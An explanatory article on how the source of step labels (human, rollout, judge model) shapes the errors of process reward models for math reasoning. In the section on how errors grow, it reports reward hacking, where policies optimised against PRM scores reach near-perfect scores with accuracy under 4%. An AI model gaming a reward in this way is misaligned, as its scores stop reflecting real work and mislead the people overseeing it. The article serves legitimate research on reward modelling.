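# How the source of step labels shapes the errors of process reward models

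## Process reward models and the step labels they learn from

A process reward model (PRM) scores a written solution step by step. Researchers train PRMs mainly to check the reasoning that language models write out before answering, which often contains mistakes. The older alternative, an outcome reward model (ORM), gives the whole solution a single score and is usually trained on whether final answers were right. Training a PRM requires a label for every step. People can supply these labels, a program can compute them from a language model's attempts to finish the solution, or a language model can read and judge each step. These sources measure slightly different things, which affects how the trained model scores steps.

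Take a small problem. A tank holds 64 litres and contains 16; what fraction of it is full, in lowest terms? A language model writes:

1. The tank is 16/64 full.
2. Cancel the 6 on top against the 6 below, which leaves 1/4.
3. So the tank is 1/4 full.

The answer is right and step 2 is wrong. Digits are not factors, and the same move turns 16/62 into 1/2 when its real value is 8/31. An ORM has to produce one number for this text, and because the final answer matches the answer key, its training target is 1. A PRM has to produce three numbers. If a careful person labelled the steps for soundness, the targets begin 1, 0. (What to do with step 3, which follows properly from a line reached improperly, is a matter of convention.)

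The language model that writes the solutions is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use it for a function that takes the problem and the steps so far and returns the next step. A step is one segment of the solution, usually a line or a paragraph. Where a step begins and ends is partly the researcher's choice, and Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* that a step can be as short as a single token or as long as the entire response. A prefix is the problem plus the solution up to and including a given step, so the tank solution has three prefixes. An ordinary PRM gives each prefix a score between 0 and 1, so its score for step 2 depends only on the problem and steps 1 and 2.

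### What the training loss teaches

Training a PRM is ordinary classification. Write yₜ for the label of step t and rₜ for the PRM's score on the prefix that ends there. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list among the standard objectives. Summed over the steps of one solution, it is

L = −Σₜ [ yₜ log rₜ + (1 − yₜ) log(1 − rₜ) ]

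When the label is 1, the second term is zero and the penalty is −log rₜ, which is about 0.05 for a score of 0.95 and about 3 for a score of 0.05. When the label is 0, these two penalties are swapped. An ORM's loss has the same form, with one label and one score for the whole solution.

The formula uses whatever label yₜ the dataset holds, whether or not that label reflects correctness. Suppose the PRM gives the same score r to a group of prefixes it cannot distinguish, and a share q of them carry the label 1. Its expected loss on the group is −q log r − (1 − q) log(1 − r). The derivative, −q/r + (1 − q)/(1 − r), is zero only at r = q, so the expected loss is lowest when the score equals the group's average label. The same holds when the labels are fractions, and when the loss is squared error instead of cross-entropy.

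The score therefore estimates whatever the labels record. If they record people's approval, it estimates how likely a person is to approve. If they record whether solutions went on to reach the correct answer, it estimates how often such solutions do. For step 2 of the tank problem, a person's label is 0, while a label that records whether the solution reaches 1/4 is 1, so the same text and the same loss have opposite targets.

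Uesato and colleagues made almost exactly this comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Both of their reward models were language models that output "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. The ORM was trained with every step labeled by whether the solution's final answer was correct, while the PRM was trained on human labels of whether the steps so far were correct. The ORM's predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on, which seems to count against the claim that the label decides the score. The averaging argument probably explains a good part of this result. A sound opening step appears both in solutions that end well and in solutions that go wrong later, so its average outcome label can be high even where its individual label is 0. After a real mistake, the average drops. On easy problems, then, the chance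 of success can closely track the soundness of the steps, though it does not in the tank solution. The researchers also warn that the effect may be specific to the dataset.

The name "process reward model" is used both for models that estimate the probability of success and for models that locate errors, which causes confusion. *FunPRM* (2026), a paper on code generation, defines the score of a partial solution as the likelihood that it leads to a correct final answer. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) compares two open PRMs for mathematics. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM estimates the probability of success, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the first error, so a score of 0.9 means something different for each model.

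### Where the labels come from

Human labels are people's judgments of individual steps. The best-known collection is PRM800K, which OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. What counts as a good step depends on the labellers' instructions.

Rollout labels can be produced without a person reading the solution. A language model, called the completer, starts from a prefix of the solution and writes several continuations, or rollouts, each ending in a final answer. A program counts how many rollouts reach the correct answer and turns the count into a label, either yes-or-no or a fraction. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) labelled roughly 440,000 solutions this way in *Math-Shepherd*, using eight rollouts per step.

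Judge labels come from a language model prompted to read a solution and judge each step. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to check 860,000 solutions step by step. The judge needs no answer key, but it must be good enough at mathematics to spot the mistakes.

### What a PRM is for, and how its errors grow

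The simplest use is best-of-N, which samples N solutions to a problem and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A PRM scores each step, so it needs a rule for combining those scores into one, such as taking their product or minimum. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM to choose among 1,860 sampled solutions per problem and solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

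Guided search uses the PRM earlier, while the solution is still unfinished. In one of Uesato and colleagues' training set-ups, the policy generates 96 candidate next steps, the program keeps the one with the highest PRM score, and the policy continues from there until it produces a final answer or reaches 15 steps.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters of the policy itself to increase the reward it receives. Wang and colleagues used the standard algorithm PPO, with their PRM's score as the reward at the end of each step. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH.

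All of these make a PRM's errors matter more than passive scoring does. When a PRM scores a fixed set of solutions, each error makes one score wrong. Best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score, so it favors solutions that the PRM badly overrates. Suppose that one in a hundred solutions from some policy is wrong but gets a near-perfect score. In passive scoring, that makes 1% of the scores wrong. In a pool of 100 independent samples, the chance of at least one such solution is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and best-of-N will select one unless a correct solution scores higher. Guided search repeats the selection at every step and continues from whatever it selected.

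Reinforcement learning takes the problem further, because it trains the policy to produce more of the responses that a flaw in the reward model scores too highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of reward models in general, explains that the reward model learns from responses drawn from one distribution while the optimised policy produces responses from another. Accuracy on the first distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the second.

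The resulting failure, in which search or training raises the reward model's score without a matching rise in real quality, is called exploitation or reward hacking. It can be extreme. Tiwari and colleagues trained policies on competition problems with PRM scores as the only reward, and the policies got near-perfect scores while their accuracy stayed below 4%. But exploitation is not automatic. In the best-of-N experiments of Lightman and colleagues, the PRM's lead over both the ORM and a simple majority vote widened as N grew, whereas one would expect it to shrink if search had mostly been finding overrated solutions.

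### Why mathematics, and what the answer key leaves out

PRM research still relies heavily on mathematics. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), which applies PRMs to data analysis, describes existing models as focused mainly on tasks that involve no interaction with an outside environment (mathematics, code generation, reasoning over tables), with a more recent move towards agents that browse the web or write software. Mathematics is attractive because answers are easy to check. Every answer in GSM8K, for example, is an integer, so a program can grade a solution by comparing two strings. This check takes little compute, and researchers use it to label solutions for ORMs, to count successes for rollout labels and to measure accuracy when they compare methods.

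An answer key checks only the final answer, so it also passes flawed-process solutions, which reach the right answer with at least one wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The last two collections reach Olympiad difficulty. The solutions came from twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all from 2024 or before, so these percentages are weak evidence about the best systems of 2026. The trend is more informative, because flawed processes became more common as problems became harder for every one of the twelve models. The answer key is therefore least reliable as a substitute for expert reading on the hardest problems, where a substitute is most needed.

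These expert readings are the labels in ProcessBench, the usual test of whether a PRM can find mistakes. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the model must give the position of the earliest wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is none. The right output for the tank solution is 1. The benchmark stops at the earliest error because later steps are hard to judge fairly, as the convention over step 3 suggests. At least three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics read each solution, and Zheng and colleagues kept it only if three of at most five agreed. They discarded about 30% of the material, so the test probably contains fewer steps that experts disagree about than ordinary solutions do.

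A PRM gives each step a score, so the tester needs a threshold to locate an error. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and counts the solution as sound if no step does. In this test, the PRM only scores existing solutions. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that tests of error location and ranking are essential but do not examine how a PRM behaves once somebody optimises solutions against its score.

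ProcessBench reports an F1 score built from two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and b the share of sound solutions that it declares free of error. Then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

F1 is the harmonic mean of a and b, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that labels every solution correct has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its ordinary average is 50% but its F1 is 0.

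One PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on rollout labels scored a = 12.7% and b = 41.3% on the OlympiadBench problems. Its F1 is 2 × 12.7 × 41.3 / (12.7 + 41.3) = 1049.02 / 54.0, or 19.4%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 27%. Flagging the wrong step counts as a miss, so the model may have reported errors in some of the flawed solutions outside the 12.7%. The 41.3% means that it reported an error in nearly six out of ten solutions that had none. Papers often quote only the mean F1 over the four problem sets. For this model the mean is 40.1%, but its F1 ranges from 74.0% on GSM8K to below 20% on both of the Olympiad-level sets.

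## Human labels and what counts as a correct step

Researchers collect human labels to record step correctness, that is, whether a step is sound given the problem and the steps before it, regardless of what follows. Labellers also need instructions for particular cases that this definition doesn't settle, and the two studies that started this line of work gave their labellers different instructions.

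Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a GSM8K problem, its reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, if any. They defined a major mistake as a step "where the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which it would "no longer be possible to reach the correct solution without undoing that step". They then labelled every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every later step as incorrect.

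Lightman and colleagues asked labelers to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. In their appendix, a neutral step is appropriate, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. In the main text, however, neutral is a label for ambiguous steps, such as a subtly misleading one or a poor suggestion that is technically valid. A neutral label could therefore mean that a step is a harmless restatement or that it is misleading, so anyone who reuses the data has to decide how to interpret it.

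The definition of a major mistake mixes correctness with reachability. Suppose a problem asks how many numbers on a list are prime, and a step reads "from here on I look only at the odd ones". The step asserts nothing false, but if 2 is on the list, the count will be one short unless a later step adds it back. An annotator who marks this step as a major mistake is judging where it leads. Reachability still differs from success probability, which depends on how often a particular model reaches the answer. Uesato and colleagues asked only whether the answer was still reachable, and a weak model can fail almost every time from a prefix that meets this condition. *AutoPRM* (2024) reused the definition to collect human labels on GSM8K, MATH and StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions.

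The labels of Uesato and colleagues also describe the whole prefix, not the single step. Write cₜ = 1 if step t is sound given what precedes it, and 0 otherwise. Leaving reachability aside, their label for step t is

uₜ = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₜ

so one mistake makes every later label 0. In the tank problem, the values of c are 1, 0, 1 and the values of u are 1, 0, 0.

### Four hard cases

The table below shows how the wording of the instructions applies to four awkward kinds of step. It includes Zheng and colleagues' definition for ProcessBench, which covers calculation errors, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing justifications.

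| Step | Uesato and colleagues | Lightman and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| True but useless | correct | neutral | no error |
| Right result with no derivation | correct | negative if hard to verify | error if the justification was necessary |
| Valid step built on an earlier mistake | incorrect | no label | no label |
| Second error that cancels an earlier one | incorrect | no label | no label |

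In the tank problem, "64 is a power of 2" would be a true but useless step. If steps were judged only on soundness, a solution could keep adding such lines indefinitely. This problem arose in the first phase of Lightman and colleagues' data collection, when labellers extended solutions one step at a time and many solutions developed long runs of reasonable neutral steps that made little progress towards an answer. Labelling progress separately helps, but usefulness is hard to agree on. *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns models that search for documents before answering, compared the labels of two language models under an identical rubric. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the models had to decide whether the text added new useful information. Both raters were models,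 and reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the 500 samples, so the 0.12 is a rough guide to how well people would agree.

Labelling instructions differ on how much explanation a correct guess needs. If a solution to a hard problem opens with the right answer and nothing else, the step passes under the wording of Uesato and colleagues, because the information is correct. Under the longer guide that OpenAI wrote for its PRM800K labellers, a step should take no more than about 30 seconds to verify, and a step that needs pencil and paper to check is bad. That is a sensible rule for labellers, but it makes the label depend on the reader. A mathematician may see at once why a step holds when a labeller has to work it out on paper. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns partly whether a step is sound and partly whether it is well explained.

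Zheng and colleagues illustrate valid steps built on a mistake with a solution that finds x = 2 where x should be 3, then does correct algebra with the wrong value. Each later step is sound on its own, but everything the steps establish about x is suspect. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, labels these steps anyway. It counts a step as a propagated error if the step uses the earlier false claim as an essential premise, and as correct if the step doesn't rely on that claim or repairs it. This rule gives every step a label, but it requires annotators to trace which steps depend on which.

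Two errors can also cancel. In one solution printed by Uesato and colleagues, a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet rowed, over a distance of 80 feet. The model states that the boat takes on 0.2 litres for every 10 feet and concludes that it has taken on 1.6 litres. It then gives its final answer as 16, which is correct but does not follow from the previous line. The solution passes a check against the answer key, but the annotator marked the line with the 0.2 litres as wrong.

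### How OpenAI built PRM800K

All the solutions in PRM800K come from one generator, a base version of GPT-4 that Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned to put each step on its own line. The problems come from MATH's 7,500 training problems and 4,500 of its test problems, which left 500 test problems for evaluation. Labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. The training set contains about 800,000 of these labels because it excludes quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete.

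In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, labellers judged several alternative steps at each point in a solution, and many of the alternatives were repetitive. In the second phase, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and labellers checked each one only up to the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues gave two reasons for stopping there. It limited the labelling work, because checking a solution without an answer key amounts to finding its first mistake. It also made the comparison with an ORM cleaner, because both kinds of label carry the same information about a correct solution, and the human labels add only the location of the first mistake in a flawed one.

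In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled many solutions per problem, ranked them with their best PRM so far, and showed labellers the highest-scoring ones whose final answer was wrong. They called these convincing wrong-answer solutions. Such a solution must contain a mistake that the PRM has evidently missed, so labelling it gives the PRM more new information than labelling an obvious blunder. In a smaller experiment, with the large PRM standing in for the human labellers, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also skewed the data towards wrong answers, with the share of solutions that ended correctly falling from 85.1% in the first phase to 13.2% in the second. Even so, labellers judged 73% of the steps in the full dataset to be correct, since a flawed solution usually has several sound steps before its first mistake.

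Lightman and colleagues screened each labeller with 30 questions for which they had marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. Labellers had to match these gold labels at least 75% of the time. Each later round contained 10 to 20 hidden checks of the same kind, and the researchers removed labellers whose work declined too much. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because the researchers did not want to bias them towards one way of solving the problem. Zheng and colleagues later did supply reference solutions, because their experts hesitated when they were unsure how to solve an Olympiad problem, which slowed the work and lowered its quality.

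### How often people agree

Lightman and colleagues give the 75% threshold for admitting labellers but no rate of agreement between them. Uesato and colleagues measured agreement. They tested 91 candidates and admitted the 21 who found the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. They collected duplicate labels on 20% of the training problems and dropped four annotators who agreed with the others less than 75% of the time. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. The researchers acknowledge that these figures are slightly inflated because they used the same duplicated problems to decide whom to drop.

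Agreement was weaker on solutions with the right final answer. Here the annotators only had to decide whether the whole solution was sound, and they agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was 0.34. The formula is

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the observed rate of agreement and e is the rate expected by chance. Putting in 0.87 and 0.34 gives e ≈ 0.80. Most right-answer solutions are sound, so two people who nearly always answered "sound" without reading would agree about 80% of the time. Uesato and colleagues explain the difference by the material: a solution with a wrong answer often contains a fairly clear-cut mistake, whereas a fault in a solution with a right answer can be subtle. That is awkward for PRMs, because right-answer solutions are where a human reading has most to add to the answer key.

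The ProcessBench records show the same pattern with better-qualified annotators. The table gives the share of solutions in the finished benchmark on which the first three experts agreed, so that no fourth or fifth expert was needed.

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% |

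Weighted by the number of solutions in each group, the first three experts agreed on about 66% of the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues had discarded about 30% of the original solutions, nearly all of which lacked expert agreement, so the first three experts agreed on roughly 0.66 × 0.70, or 46%, of everything they read.

That figure makes step correctness look worse defined than it probably is. The experts had to name the exact step where a solution went wrong, so three people who all saw that it was flawed could still choose different steps, and a longer solution gave them more to choose from. If all three judged a solution sound, they agreed automatically. The difficulty is not limited to mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) had three annotators do the same task on problems in science and logic. Only two of the three agreed on between 7.9% and 28.0% of the solutions it kept, depending on the field,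 and it discarded about 15% overall.

Experts can agree on a label and still be wrong. In fewer than 1% of cases, mostly at Olympiad level, the ProcessBench experts found no error in a solution whose final answer did not match the reference answer. Zheng and colleagues removed these cases because either the experts or the reference must have been wrong. This check does not cover solutions with correct final answers, so any errors the experts missed in those solutions would remain in the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate, especially on the hardest problems.

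### The errors that human labels pass on

Some label errors are simple annotator mistakes. Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly chosen solutions that had correct final answers but that annotators had marked as flawed. In one, which they considered correct, the annotator had objected to a blank line before the answer. Independent estimates of how many PRM800K labels are wrong are rare. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the dataset's accuracy at around 80%, but this figure is rough because they mention it only to put their own machine-labelled data in context. The accuracy figure for their own data counts whole solutions, and the PRM800K figure presumably does too. If so, at almost 11 labels per solution, an error rate of only 2% per label would leave about one solution in five with a wrong label, since 0.98¹¹ is about 0.80.

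Lightman and colleagues give an example of a counting error that their PRM missed and that a hurried labeller could easily miss too. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and then Bob moves a random ball to hers. The problem asks for the probability that both bags end up with the same contents as at the start. The solution counts five favourable outcomes, one per colour. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so there are ten, and the answer is 10/30, not 5/30. If labellers often miss such errors, the PRM learns to mark them as correct. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, and when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if its estimated chance of being negative exceeded 20%. They do not identify the cause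 of the bias, so it is weak evidence that labellers missed errors.

How to count neutral labels is more a matter of convention than of accuracy. Lightman and colleagues counted them as positive, as did Zheng and colleagues when they trained a PRM on PRM800K. In best-of-1860 selection, with the product of the step scores as the solution's score, counting neutral as positive solved 78.2% of problems and counting it as negative solved 77.4%. With the minimum step score instead, the figures were 77.6% and 77.8%. The choice therefore hardly affects selection accuracy, though it changes what a score means. The PathFinder-PRM model in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) uses another convention. In its training data, a neutral step is free of error but not optimal, and "step correctness" applies only to steps that are both, so a neutral step does not count as correct.

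PRM800K also covers a narrow range of writing and problems. GPT-4 wrote every solution, whereas ProcessBench used twelve models, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may learn to recognise mistakes as GPT-4 makes them. The PRM of Lightman and colleagues still beat their ORM on more than 200 recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics. With best-of-100, it selected a correct solution for 72.9% of questions, against 63.8% for the ORM, though the same generator wrote those solutions too. Zeng and colleagues used a PRM that they describe as trained on PRM800K to weight votes among sampled answers. Compared with an ordinary majority vote, accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

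The second phase of PRM800K normally selected solutions with wrong answers, so it passed over most flawed solutions that reached the right answer. Most of the mistakes in the dataset therefore led to a wrong answer, and few cancelled out or happened not to matter. A PRM can still learn from wrong-answer solutions that digits are not factors, but it is trained on few solutions whose flaws an answer key can't detect.

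Finally, nearly all the labels in PRM800K stop at the first mistake, so the loss gives the PRM no target for later steps. Its score for step 3 of the tank problem is therefore an extrapolation from prefixes that labellers considered sound. This does little harm if the PRM catches the mistake at step 2, but if it misses that mistake, it has not been trained to treat a suspicious later result as a sign of an earlier error. The labels of Uesato and colleagues do give these later steps a target of 0, so two PRMs trained on human labels can score the same late step in opposite ways, each consistent with its training.

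### What the first comparisons found

Uesato and colleagues reported in 2022 that models with similar final-answer accuracy can differ widely in how often their reasoning contains errors. They trained one 70-billion-parameter policy to imitate the written solutions in GSM8K, and another with reinforcement learning based on final answers. With majority voting over 96 samples, the imitating policy got 22.3% of the test problems wrong and the answer-trained policy 23.5%. Trace error, the share of right-answer solutions with at least one wrong step, was 11.4% for the imitating policy and 19.8% for the answer-trained one.

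The choice of reward model mattered less. Selecting among the imitating policy's solutions with the PRM reduced final-answer error to 14.1% and trace error to 3.5%, compared with 14.8% and 4.4% with the ORM. These trace errors are too close to separate, because they average the verdicts of two raters who often disagreed. The study's best system had a trace error of 3.4%, but 6.8% of its solutions were considered flawed by at least one rater and none by both.

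A year later, Lightman and colleagues found a clear advantage for human step labels in a best-of-N test on MATH. Their large PRM and ORM had been trained on different solutions, so they also ran a smaller controlled comparison in which the large PRM supplied the labels and only the label type varied. Step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. They attribute the difference from the 2022 result to the amount of data. Uesato and colleagues had human labels for only 1,560 solutions, and the controlled comparison also found that a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling. Both results are too old to show current performance, since they come from a 2022 model and base GPT-4. The 2023 comparison also scored only final answers, so a PRM was not penalized for selecting solutions with flawed reasoning if their final answers were correct.

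## Rollout labels and the chance of eventual success

Rollout labels replace the human reader with a completer and an answer key. In the *Math-Shepherd* procedure of Wang and colleagues, a program cuts the solution after a step, has the completer write K rollouts from there, and finds the number s of rollouts that reach the right answer. The program can then give the step a hard label, which is 1 if s is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, or a soft label, which is s/K.

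If three of eight rollouts succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.375. The program repeats this for each step, so a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts.

Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. As the completer, they used a third model, LLemma-7B, which they had fine-tuned on an enlarged set of mathematics problems. They trained the PRM on hard labels, mainly for convenience, because a language model can learn these by producing one of two special tokens, here standing for "has potential" and "no potential". These labels match their definition of a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They took this idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which game-playing programs rate a position by playing on from it. The definition does not require a step to be true, and they acknowledge that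 it introduces some noise.

### The completer is part of the definition

Both kinds of label depend on one probability:

V(prefix) = P(right answer | prefix, completer)

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, derive the chance of eventual success from the standard set-up of reinforcement learning. The state is the prefix, and the action is the next step. The reward is 0 until the solution ends, and then 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Since the total reward is either 0 or 1, its expected value equals the probability of a right answer. In reinforcement learning, this is the value of the state, and it depends on the policy, because another policy would continue the solution differently.

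Suppose a partial solution is correct so far and only a difficult integral remains. If a strong completer finishes it nine times in ten and a weak one once in fifty, V is 0.9 for the first and 0.02 for the second, although the steps are identical. More rollouts will not close this gap, because each value is correct for its own completer. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticize rollout labels on this basis, arguing that whether a step is correct should not depend on which model continues from it.

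An experiment in *Math-Shepherd* shows that rollout labels depend on the completer. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and measured how much rollout labels differed from the hand labels. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, the difference was much larger when they left the test questions out of its training data. Only the completer's familiarity with the questions had changed. They concluded that a completer works better if it has already seen the questions.

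A more capable completer does not reliably produce labels that agree better with human ones. Xie and colleagues used seven Qwen2.5 models as completers to label steps from PRM800K that already had human labels. The share of steps on which the hard labels matched the human ones ranged from 61.0% for a general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters to 66.5% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model tuned for mathematics. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%.

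*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined where rollout labels disagree with expert labels on ProcessBench. It ran four completers, with eight rollouts per step, and compared the first step from which every rollout failed with the first error that experts marked. It also measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch. When a completer rarely solved a problem, its rollouts tended to place the error too early, because it often failed even from a correct prefix. The pattern of errors placed too late differed by model. For a strong Qwen model, they clustered on problems it usually solved, but for a Llama model they were spread more evenly.

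The completer is often a different model from the one the PRM later scores. In *Math-Shepherd*, the labels reflect LLemma-7B's chance of reaching the correct answer, but Wang and colleagues used PRMs trained on them as rewards for LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B may be able to reach the correct answer from a step where LLemma-7B rarely does.

V is misleading when researchers treat it as a judgement of whether a step is sound, but it is still useful in guided search. A sound step can lead into a calculation that the policy will never finish, and a PRM that scores only soundness won't detect this. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider models that estimate V particularly well suited to search, even though they criticise rollout labels as a way of training PRMs.

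### What more rollouts change

A rollout label can differ from a step's correctness because it estimates V, the chance of eventual success, and because a handful of rollouts gives only a rough estimate of V. More rollouts reduce only the sampling error.

Write p for the true value of V at some prefix. The number of successes in K rollouts follows a binomial distribution, so the soft label equals p on average, with a standard error of

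√( p(1 − p) / K )

If the completer succeeds from a prefix with probability p = 0.5, a soft label based on K = 8 rollouts has a standard error of 0.18 and will be 0.25 or less about one time in seven. Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. As K grows, the soft label converges to p, so if p is 0.1 because the problem is hard, the label of a correct step approaches 0.1.

Sun and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same K results has a lower variance. They get round this limit by also using results from the next step. V at a prefix equals the average of V over the prefixes one step longer, weighted by how likely the completer is to write each next step, so rollouts from the next step also help estimate V at the current one. A suitable weighted sum of the two estimates is still an estimate of V, but it has a lower variance and needs no extra rollouts.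 In their simulation, eight rollouts combined in this way were about as precise as ten ordinary ones. On the 500-problem MATH test set, the method raised best-of-32 accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

Hard labels behave differently. All K rollouts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

P(hard label = 1) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

| True success probability p | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
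| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.83 | >0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.94 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

If the completer succeeds from a prefix one time in twenty, that prefix gets the hard label 1 about a third of the time with eight rollouts and almost always with 64. As the number of rollouts, K, grows, every prefix with any chance of success eventually gets a 1, whether or not its steps are sound. The meaning of a hard label therefore depends on K.

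Hard labels mark a step correct if any of K rollouts from it succeeds. A PRM trained on them therefore estimates 1 − (1 − p)^K rather than p, the completer's chance of success from that step. If the PRM learned these labels perfectly, the usual ProcessBench threshold of 0.5 would correspond to p = 1 − 0.5^(1/K). The PRM would then flag a step only if the completer's chance of success from it was below about 8% for K = 8, or about 1% for K = 64.

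*Math-Shepherd* contains some evidence of this drift. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer, hard labels matched the researchers' own labels on 86% of 160 steps at K = 4, but accuracy fell as K rose further. Wang and colleagues suspected false positives, which the formula predicts. The soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones as K rose. With a sample this small, the 86% has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so modest differences between values of K could be due to chance.

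### Finding the first failure by binary search

*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that uses binary search to find the first mistake in a solution without labelling every step. It takes a solution with a wrong final answer and divides it into about 16 pieces. Suppose the mistake is in piece 11. The method runs eight rollouts from the end of piece 8, and some succeed, so it searches the second half. All eight fail from the end of piece 12, some succeed from piece 10, and all fail from piece 11. This locates the mistake with 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts, whereas testing all 16 pieces would take 128. In general, the number of rollouts grows with K log M instead of KM, where K is the number of rollouts per test and M is the number of pieces.

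This works only if the hard labels form a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s. Luo and colleagues state that they assume no false positives or false negatives. This means the completer must succeed at least once from every tested prefix before the first mistake, and never from a prefix that contains it.

Suppose instead that the mistake is in piece 3, but the completer corrects it in one rollout out of five. At least one of eight rollouts from the end of piece 8 then succeeds with probability 0.83. The search moves to pieces 9 to 16 and cannot return, so it treats the faulty piece as correct. The search can also make the opposite error. If piece 8 is sound but the completer succeeds from it only 5% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.66, and the search looks for a mistake in the sound first half. Labelling every piece might reveal the problem through an inconsistent sequence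 such as 1, 0, 1, but a binary search tests too few pieces to show such a pattern.

Luo and colleagues tried to make the assumption safer by filtering the questions. They ran 32 attempts at each question and dropped those with no right answers as too hard and those with no wrong answers as too easy. The filter is mild enough to keep a question that the model solved only once in 32 attempts. If the model's true success rate on that question is 1/32, eight rollouts from the question alone will all fail about 78% of the time.

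The method also saves work by keeping its rollouts in a tree. When a prefix has both successful and failed rollouts, the program can search any of the failed ones next. It first selects failures from prefixes with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes that the model usually avoids. This idea comes from Lightman and colleagues, who gave their labellers convincing solutions with wrong answers. Luo and colleagues report that their method produced 15 million labelled examples, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step with the same computing budget, and call this a 75-fold gain in efficiency. Binary search alone saves only a factor of about four on a 16-piece solution, so most of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. The 75-fold figure also doesn't account for the accuracy of the labels.

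Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.5 million of these examples and used it to weight the votes among 64 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned Gemini Pro. The weighted vote solved 69.4% of the 500 MATH test problems. They compare this with the 51% that the model scores on its own, but an ordinary majority vote already reaches 67.2%. Voting weighted by a PRM trained on the human-labelled PRM800K reaches 67.6%, nine problems fewer than their method. The test counts only final answers, so a PRM can do well on it by estimating V accurately, even if it is poor at locating mistakes.

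### Why any success counts

A hard label can require more than one rollout to succeed before a step counts as correct. Requiring half of them to succeed, for example, would guard against lucky successes. Zhang and colleagues tested cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8 on 3 million training examples with eight rollouts per step. Performance fell as the cut-off rose, both in best-of-8 selection and on ProcessBench. The most lenient rule, which labels a step wrong only if all eight rollouts fail, performed best.

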